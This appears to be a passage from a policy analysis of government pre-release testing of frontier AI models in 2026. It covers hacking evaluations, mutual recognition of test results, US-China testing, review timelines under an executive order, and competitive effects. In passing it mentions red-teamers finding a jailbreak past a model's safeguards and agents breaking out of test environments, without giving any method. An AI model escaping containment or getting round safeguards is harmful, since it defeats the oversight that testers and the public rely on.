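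The author also regards K3 as proof that governments can work quickly, since the results came out a week after the model's launch. By contrast, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The author estimates that regular testing, including of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year, which is six times CAISI's budget.

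The partnership has been easier for Chinese models than for American ones. This was clear in September, when the White House asked for new American models to be held back from UK AISI.

### How drug regulators came to rely on each other

UK AISI and CAISI have not publicly agreed to accept each other's tests in place of their own. US and European drug regulators have an agreement of this kind for factory inspections. A factory in Ireland that exported medicines to the United States could once expect both European and US inspectors. Under an arrangement that took effect in November 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can rely on inspections that the EU's national inspectorates carry out in the EU, and they can rely on the FDA's inspections in the United States.

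The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 but never fully put its section on drug factory inspections into effect, because the FDA had not established that every European inspectorate was equivalent to its own. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 FDA staff observed European inspectorates as they audited one another, and the FDA then judged each country separately. It had accepted eight countries by November 2017 and the last of the 28 EU members in July 2019.

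The agreement is also narrow. It covers how well a factory makes its products, while each side still decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. The regulators at first left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. Either side may send its own inspectors if it has doubts.

### Aircraft certificates and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators go further by relying on one another's judgement of the product itself. The authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies the design, and other countries validate that certificate without repeating every test. For an American aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on features that are new or subject to different European rules, and relies on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for much of the rest.

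The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a wrong reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. An international panel that reviewed the FAA's work found that FAA staff had not understood MCAS well enough, partly because Boeing's certification documents did not present the system as a whole. Foreign authorities that had relied on the FAA were exposed to the same gap in understanding.

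China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and EASA grounded it a day later, both before the FAA did. EASA then carried out its own review and test flights. It let the MAX return in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with some conditions of its own. It also said it would examine the safety-critical parts of later Boeing designs more closely. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until 2023.

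The regulators kept the system of validation after the crashes, but EASA now accepts less without checking it. EASA could make this change because it still had engineers and test pilots who could examine a Boeing aircraft themselves. A regulator that had given up its own experts to save money would still have had the right to refuse an aircraft, but little basis for deciding when to do so.

### Which of these conditions AI testing meets

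Both arrangements depend on comparable standards, on each regulator having examined the other's work, and on a right to refuse. AI testing partly meets each of these conditions.

The law is less ready than the science for countries to accept each other's test results. Testers in three countries have obtained ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 within about 7 points of one another, so they can evidently measure roughly the same thing. But a government can accept a foreign test in place of its own only if it requires one. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped in twenty jurisdictions were legally binding, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings. The exception is the EU's requirement that developers evaluate models, which a foreign test might help them meet.

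No institute is known to have audited another as thoroughly as the FDA audited its European counterparts. The 2024 pilot came closest, because the three institutes read one another's code and used what they found to correct a score. Such checks have become harder since the United States missed the agent exercise and CAISI stopped publishing.

Any government can reject another's test, but it needs access to the model to run a better one, and it can count on that access only if the weights are open. Even then, a well-founded objection may achieve less than it would in aviation, because EASA could keep the 737 MAX out of European airspace but no regulator can recall downloaded weights.

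A developer can also change a hosted model at any time, whereas Boeing needs approval to make a significant change to a certified design. An American test result may therefore not apply to the version on sale in Britain.

The drug agreement suggests that a country could start modestly by accepting another country's measurements while still making its own decisions. Britain could accept an American score for the hacking ability of a particular model file if it came with the test settings and logs, repeat a sample of the tasks, and decide for itself whether the score was tolerable. This approach suits open-weight models best.

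Schwab and colleagues cite opposing views on the prospects for international coordination. Analysts at Chatham House think meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Others expect "convergence through practice", as voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments and standards. The history of drug inspections supports the gradual view, but drug regulators needed nearly twenty years, and eighteen months of AI progress would make most of a testing agreement's technical details obsolete.

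### Testing in China and talks between rivals

The network's members are mostly US allies, and none makes the leading open-weight models that worry the US government. Belfield noted in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had committed to setting up an AI safety body. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of institutes such as UK AISI.

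Chinese organisations also test foreign models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a study of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas of risk. The areas included hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception and self-replication. For each area, the researchers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger.

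No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The hacking result is out of date, since models released in 2026 are far more capable hackers. But the laboratory chose many of the same dangers as CAISI and UK AISI, so the two sides could start without a dispute over what to measure.

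The laboratory based the tests on a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Concordia AI also runs a platform that compares the risks of Chinese, American and European models.

Chinese testers have less access than CAISI does, because the strongest American models are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them in China. A Chinese institute would need consent from Anthropic, and very probably from the US government, to measure what Mythos could do with its safeguards off.

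The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not yet about that kind of access. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if an agent escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese server, but it would not require either government to show the other how it tests models.

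### What a rival could gain from joint testing

A rival could learn from joint testing how to get more out of a model. The American testers in the 2024 pilot gained several points by writing better instructions, and the same skill would help someone using a model to find software flaws. The test questions may be sensitive too. Canada's institute, whose advice UK AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold hacking and weapons questions and the details of successful jailbreaks. That advice is for evaluators in general, and the case for secrecy is stronger when the partner is a rival.

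A joint test could also give credibility to a rival. If CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory found no serious problem in a Chinese model, its developer could advertise American approval, and few customers would read the list of what the test left out.

How serious these risks are depends on what the two sides share. The network has mostly used open-weight models and public benchmarks, so its members learned little about the models that outsiders could not have learned. The United States and China could do the same without meeting in a laboratory. Each could run an agreed public test on the same downloaded model and publish its own scores and settings. Neither would have to endorse the other's judgement, and anyone with enough computing power could check whether the results were false.

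This reply works less well for the most dangerous capabilities. A government could safely share a school mathematics test with anyone, but the results would not show whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. A secure enclave could in principle keep the test questions and the model weights hidden, if both sides trusted the chips. Until then, the two countries could more easily compare how agents break out of test environments, since neither gains from an agent that its own operators cannot control.

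## How long testing takes

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. Testing the model and writing the assessment therefore took at most 22 days, and the public waited another nine days for the result.

Results for Kimi K3 were published much sooner. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on the 23rd, which covered only hacking and which they called preliminary. UK AISI still planned to run its standard hacking tests on K3 once the weights were out.

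CAISI had worked at this speed before, in its test of DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, but the results then stayed inside the government for months.

| Model | Interval | Length | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Release to end of test, 2025 | 7 days at most | Testing only |
| GLM-5.2 | Release (16 June) to finished assessment (8 July) | 22 days | Tests of capabilities, safeguards and hijacking |
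| GLM-5.2 | Release to publication (17 July) | 31 days | The same, plus clearance to publish |
| Kimi K3 | Launch (16 July) to publication (23 July) | 7 days | Hacking tests only |
| GLM-5.3 | Launch (14 August) to publication (17 September) | 34 days | Includes two weeks before the weights were due |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export order (12 June) to its removal (30 June) | 18 days | Repairs, checks and negotiation |
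| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview (26 June) to general launch (9 July) | 13 days | Restricted access at the government's request |

### What the dates show for American models

The intervals for the American models measure how long the US government kept them from the public. Testing may have taken more or less time.

OpenAI had shown the government what GPT-5.6 could do before the limited preview began on 26 June, so officials may have started work before then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch for that day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that news of the administration's approval for a broad launch came on 8 July and that the model went on general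 release the next day. The public therefore waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had intended. Forlini adds that Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but doesn't say how long before.

For Fable 5, the 18 days include the time Anthropic needed to train a new classifier and to talk with the government. Before launch, testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. If the total was 2,000 hours, the same work would take one person 50 working weeks, a team of ten five weeks, or a team of fifty one week. A government with few testers therefore needs either a long review period or a short list of questions.

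### Where the time goes

Evaluators begin by getting access to the model and setting it up. For an open-weight model, they can start as soon as the files are released, but they need time to check their settings, as the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3 showed. For a closed model, this stage can include a contract, security arrangements and a decision about which safeguards to switch off. These steps caused most of the delay in the secure-enclave pilots.

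Automated testing is the easiest stage to speed up. Each question is independent of the others, so evaluators who can pay for enough computers can run hundreds of copies of the model at once and repeat each question many times without waiting longer. But stronger models get nearly full marks on older tests, so someone has to write harder ones, which can take much longer than running them. Evaluators can write these tests before a model arrives.

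In expert red-teaming, people look for ways past the safeguards. Several people can work at once, alongside the automated tests, but each person's next attempt depends on the last. The work also has no natural end, because a month without a successful jailbreak shows only that these testers did not find one in that time. Better safeguards therefore make this stage longer. Even after thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a method the government considered serious enough to act on.

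Long agent tasks have a similar limit. UK AISI and CAISI could run K3's ten attempts at the simulated company network in parallel, but each step within an attempt depended on the one before, so more computers could not make any single attempt faster. This stage also takes longer as models improve. A weak model gets stuck early and the tester can stop the run, while a stronger one may keep working until it has used up its whole allowance. Testers then need longer tasks to find out where the stronger model fails.

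Evaluators must also interpret the results, and long tasks leave long records to read. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, for example, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. Another model can read the records faster than a person, but automated graders often disagreed with human reviewers in the international agent tests. More capable agents do more between the instruction and the answer, so checking their work properly will probably take longer.

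Clearance to publish depends mainly on officials. It took up to nine days for GLM-5.2 and months for DeepSeek-R1. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, so the halt either was incomplete at first or did not apply to every model.

Automated tests, red-teaming and long agent tasks can all run at the same time, so the total time is roughly

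T = set-up + max(automated tests, red-teaming, long agent tasks) + analysis + clearance.

Suppose set-up takes three days, automated tests four, red-teaming ten, long agent tasks six, analysis five and clearance nine. These stages would take 37 days if done one after another, or 27 if the three testing stages ran in parallel. Doubling the number of computers might cut the automated tests from four days to two, but the total would still be 27 because red-teaming is the longest of the three. If officials agreed in advance on what they would publish and cut clearance to two days, the total would fall to 20.

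Apart from the nine days of clearance, these figures are invented, and in practice analysis overlaps with testing. Judging by them, CAISI could save more time with extra red-teamers and a fixed rule for publication than with more computing power. Testing for fewer dangers, as with K3, also saves time, but assessing K3 for biological weapons or hijacking risks would have required other tests and probably other experts.

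### From 90 days to 30

Through most of 2025, American developers and CAISI could negotiate the length of each test privately. In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration drafted an executive order with a general limit. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

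Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him with concerns.

He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, with a limit of 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the new limit the only substantive change, but BGR identifies another. The May draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, while the signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce through that director. This could give the department's leaders, who had held up the DeepSeek-R1 results, more influence over CAISI's part in a review.

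BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls the shorter period a minor win for the industry. He argues that Sacks prevailed on the delay but lost overall, because the rest of the order stayed almost the same.

The measured times give some idea of what each limit would allow. A hacking test like K3's would fit into 14 days, and a 22-day assessment like GLM-5.2's would fit into 30. If that assessment found a serious flaw, the developer would need time to repair it and the testers time to check the repair. Anthropic and the government took 18 days over Fable 5, so a similar repair would bring the total to 40 days. The 90-day limit would have left room for this and a second round, but it would also have allowed a much longer delay when the first test found nothing.

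### When the 30 days begin and end

Under the order printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, before everyone else has it. News reports usually describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

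The public may wait longer than 30 days, as Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. They describe government access first, then a limited release to partners, and later a broad release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' period can last. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for 13 days, as long as GPT-5.6's limited preview, the public would wait 43 days.

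The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government five days and still be within the terms of the order. It could also give none. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or a requirement for government approval. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control over when they release their models.

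The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the system amounts to licensing. It points to the export controls placed on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order, and to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress has not explicitly authorized such a system and that the administration has kept the rules secret.

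WilmerHale is right about the text of the order, but a developer planning a launch in July 2026 also had to consider what had just happened to Anthropic. If the developer refused a request for more time, the government might respond with an export-control letter. Levi and colleagues mention milder consequences, such as being less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner. A nominal 30-day limit offers little certainty if the government can ask for a further delay that no company wants to refuse.

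### The secret threshold

The review applies to a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold. The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons in this test, although CAISI works on both. A model that is unusually helpful with biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore not be covered.

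WilmerHale notes that the earlier agreements between developers and the Commerce Department did not include classified evaluation by national security agencies. Secrecy protects the test questions, but it can slow a review because the developer may need staff with security clearances before it can discuss the results in detail. Levi and colleagues advise companies to get these clearances in advance.

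A developer cannot look up the threshold to see whether to leave a month free before launch, but it can ask the government about a model that is still in development. If it asks early enough, the answer need not delay the launch.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider would catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. She acknowledges that this would add time, but considers the delay manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. The centres would add less delay if they reviewed the tests before any model arrived than if they had to recheck each model within the same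 30 days.

### The August framework and its exemption

On 4 August, White House staff presented the completed framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but the administration did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" for rules on such an important technology.

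The main terms leaked the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Its sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. Many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework.

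The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This avoids reviewing an early version that behaves differently from the final one. But it leaves the developer less time to act on a bad result, and a major fix could change the model enough that the testers would have to repeat some of their work. A developer could submit an early version for the long agent tasks and the final one for a shorter check, although there is no report that the framework provides for this.

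Open-weight models are exempt, wherever they come from. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that White House officials told American companies about the exemption at the meeting on 4 August. It calls the decision a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

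The exemption exists partly because the scheme relies on companies that want good relations with the US government, and a Chinese developer has much less reason to seek them. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He describes the framework as a way to cooperate before release, and says the administration is separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

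This explanation does not cover American open-weight models, whose developers do want good relations with Washington. If OpenAI prepared a powerful open-weight model, the framework as reported would not give the government 30 days of access to it. OpenAI could still offer the model to CAISI under their separate agreement.

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended a flexible, voluntary approach by saying that a regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after it was adopted. His concern is reasonable for detailed technical rules, since a hacking test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy next year. A duty to give testers access for a fixed number of days would not go out of date in the same way.

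### Developments since October

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The White House reversed its position on British testers that month, but this did not settle what the framework allowed.

The administration has put more of its public effort into self-policing by companies. Under the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines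 are for setting up the process and do not cover how long an auditor should have with a model.

Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be about 1 February 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new ones. Neither step, as reported, changes the 30-day limit or brings open-weight models into the review.

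### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai voluntarily set a waiting period before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. During the two weeks before the weights were due, it gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios. It also launched a programme that let maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code for flaws.

Like the American plan, this gives defenders an early chance to use the model. Some American industry officials had also wanted a two-week limit in the executive order. But Z.ai set the deadline, chose the partners and would decide whether a bad result should further delay the release of the weights, and outsiders could not require a longer delay.

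The two-week delay was also too short for a thorough outside assessment at CAISI's usual pace. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the date Z.ai had set for releasing the weights. CAISI could have run a week of hacking tests, like those on K3, during the delay if it had obtained suitable access to the hosted model.

Strengthening the refusals before publication may stop a casual user from getting dangerous help, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 afterwards. The two weeks may have been more useful to the maintainers who repaired their software in that time, since a repaired program stays safer however people later modify the model.

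### Why a late result matters more for open weights

When testers find a flaw in a closed model after release, the developer can still change the model or its filters for every user. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June and brought it back with a new classifier. A faster test would have reduced the harm, because people could exploit the flaw until Anthropic switched the model off, but the late test was still useful. If CAISI had found on 8 July that GLM-5.2 was too dangerous to release, Z.ai could not have taken back the copies people had downloaded over the previous 22 days.

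Test results can also arrive in time and still change nothing. Moonshot published the K3 weights on schedule, four days after UK AISI and CAISI reported on the model's capabilities. Four days would have been very little time for a substantial repair, and neither the UK nor the US government could order Moonshot to wait.

The American review therefore gives the government up to 30 days with closed models, which developers can still repair after release, but no time with open-weight models, even though developers cannot recall them. The administration could have invited open-weight developers to take part voluntarily. They might still have objected. BGR reports a general fear in the industry that a voluntary system will become mandatory, and Anthropic's experience in June made that fear more reasonable.

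For foreign models, evaluators may be able to test between a model's launch on the developer's service and the release of its weights. Moonshot left 11 days between the two, and Z.ai planned 14. If CAISI prepared its tests and obtained access in advance, it could report on hacking before the weights came out in either case, though it would have to test through the developer's servers. A developer could eliminate the gap by publishing the weights on the day of launch.

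## Whether review before release puts domestic developers behind

While American officials examine a closed model for up to 30 days, Moonshot or Z.ai can publish a competing model's weights without waiting for review. Opponents of review fear that American developers will lose their lead over Chinese ones as a result. They reason that review delays domestic models but not foreign ones, so customers who would have paid for a domestic model would choose a foreign one instead. With less revenue and usage data, domestic developers would improve their models more slowly.

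President Trump made this argument briefly on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of his executive order on AI security. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker". He may also have had a practical reason, since people familiar with the plans told Nextgov that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

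National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation", as The Straits Times reported. He was defending voluntary review against mandatory rules, so he does not object to all testing before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that required tests would slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage to competitors abroad.

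David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If he is right about the size of the lead, a 30-day delay would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it.

### Subtracting the delay from the lead

The American lead is the time between an American model's release and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. Testers' estimates of this lead range from about four months to about eight, depending on the model and the skill they measure. If review delays American releases and Chinese releases stay on schedule, the lead in public availability shrinks by the length of the delay.

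| Delay to American releases | Remaining lead if L is 4 months | Remaining lead if L is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6's limited preview) | 3.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 30 days (the signed order's limit) | 3 months | 7 months |
| 43 days (both, one after the other) | 2.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 90 days (the draft order's limit) | 1 month | 5 months |

None of these delays would put Chinese models ahead, but a 90-day review would leave an American lead of only one month. That is smaller than the differences between testers' estimates, so nobody could be sure that the best publicly available hacking model was still American. Trump's worry was therefore much more reasonable about the draft than about the order he signed 12 days later.

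The table assumes that review adds its full length to the release date. Developers also run their own final checks, and the government can test the same version at the same time. If the developer's checks take T days and the government's take R, review adds only

d = max(0, R − T).

If a 30-day review began at the same time as a developer's planned 20 days of final checks, it would delay release by 10 days. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology. A review could overlap with only part of that time, because the White House wants to examine a version close to the final one, which may exist only for the last few weeks.

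American developers hold models back, so release dates also understate their lead. ChinaTalk adds two months to the usual estimate of about seven months for this reason. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, says in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

Review before release need not reduce this private lead, since the developer's staff can use a model to help build its successor while officials test it. The government also sees the model earlier than it otherwise would, which matters more for national security than when the public can buy it. However, the framework the White House presented in August reportedly limits which employees may use a model during the review. If the researchers working on the next model can't use the current one, this restriction could set the developer back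 more than the late launch does.

### From a late release to slower progress

If every American release comes a month late, American models still improve at the same speed as before. The lead falls by a month once and then stays there. For it to keep falling, something must also slow the rate of progress. If American developers progress more slowly by a share s, then after t months the lead is

L − d − s·t.

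If progress slowed by 5 per cent, developers would lose as much time over 20 months as they would from a single 30-day delay. Over five years they would lose three months, so even a small slowdown eventually matters more than the delay.

A shortage of testers could have a similar effect. The median time between a leading American developer's frontier model releases has been 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023, according to R&D World (2026). If all five companies that have agreements with CAISI kept to that pace, the government would have about three models under review at any time with a 30-day period and about nine with a 90-day one. If it could review only one model per company at a time and took the full 90 days over each, a company's seventh model would wait about eight months for its review to begin. The 30-day limit prevents such a queue, but overstretched testers would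 then have to be less thorough.

Opponents of review are usually concerned that the delay would reduce developers' revenue. While a new model is under review, its developer continues to sell the previous one, which would typically be seven weeks older. As long as the American lead is longer than the delay, that older model should still outperform Chinese models, so customers who want the strongest model available have little reason to switch.

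The events of June 2026 are a rough test of whether review before release puts domestic developers behind. Anthropic had switched off Fable 5, and the administration was asking OpenAI to let it approve GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the same month. But Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at coding and hacking in CAISI's tests, so companies that had lost Fable 5 did not need to replace it with a Chinese model. It is not publicly known how many switched to one anyway.

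Other customers choose on price. R&D World reports that DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro to about $0.44 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro's output costs about a thirtieth as much, so a customer willing to accept a weaker model has reason to leave OpenAI whether or not the government reviews OpenAI's next release.

Chinese developers may also earn little from the customers they win. People who download weights often pay the developer nothing, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk concludes that revenue lost by American developers would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. This weakens the argument, but a month without sales of a new model still leaves an American company with less to spend on computing power.

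The harm from a delayed release depends largely on whether customers come back. In 2025 the most-used model on the coding platform Cursor changed almost every month, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Users who switch that easily will return when the delayed model arrives. Companies that build on downloaded weights are harder to win back. DoorDash thinks replacing one embedded model could take six months, and roughly 70 per cent of adapted models on Hugging Face started from Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A delay would therefore do the most lasting damage to American developers of open-weight models, whom the August framework exempts.

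Testing also has a direct cost. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the evaluations in bills such as California's SB 53 would cost a large developer about $25 million, around a thousandth of what it might spend training its next flagship model. Employees of AI companies told the blog's author that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 per cent of training costs. He allows another 1 per cent for outside audits and other likely demands, so a country that could otherwise train models ten times as large as China's could train them 9.8 times as large.

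The post equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, losing 2 per cent of its computing power sets a developer back by three to six days. The estimate is rough, and the author was not considering a 30-day government review. But even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the direct setback from testing would be no greater than that from one 30-day shift.

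### What happens to Chinese releases in the meantime

The second step of the argument, that foreign models come out on time, is doubtful because Chinese developers learn from American releases. They can train on a model's outputs (distillation), copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months after American developers did. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Delaying an American model therefore also delays the Chinese developers who would learn from it.

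Let k be the share of an American delay that passes on to Chinese developers. The remaining lead is then

L − (1 − k)d.

If k is zero, the results are the same as in the table above. If k is one, Chinese releases are delayed as much as American ones and the lead doesn't change. With a four-month lead, a 90-day delay and k at one half, the remaining lead is two and a half months instead of one.

The size of k is hard to establish. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation. The institute had little direct evidence. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new defences have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If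 the defences hold, k will fall, and a delay will do less to hold Chinese developers back. But L should then grow, so the same delay would use up a smaller share of the lead.

American limits on computing power are already delaying Chinese models. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November but is late, and one person familiar with the matter expected the rule to push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. The effect will vary between companies, since DeepSeek and Z.ai are also working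 with Huawei's Chinese-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

Decisions about chip exports affect the American lead far more than a month of testing does. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China freely would cut the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold, which the blog estimates would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Its author complains that some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including Sacks, have also wanted looser controls on chips.

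Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to slow down together but accepts part of the competitive argument. He wrote in September that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She thinks American officials respond less to measured capability than to a general fear of China, encouraged by loose claims about its electricity, talent and data. If so, a nine-month lead would seem no safer to them than a six-month one. One can calculate when a delay is too long for a given lead, but the result can't persuade somebody who would reject a delay at any lead.

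### The drug lag

Some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). The comparison is useful even to people who dislike the idea, because economists and pharmacologists have studied for half a century how drug approval affects when products reach the market.

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, describes how this changed after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in several thousand babies in Europe. Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA's reviews became much longer. Thalidomide had done far less harm in the United States because the FDA caught the danger under the old safety rules.

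*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the two countries over the following decade. Nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1974 that new drug introductions in the United States had fallen from an average of 43 a year before the change to 16 a year after it.

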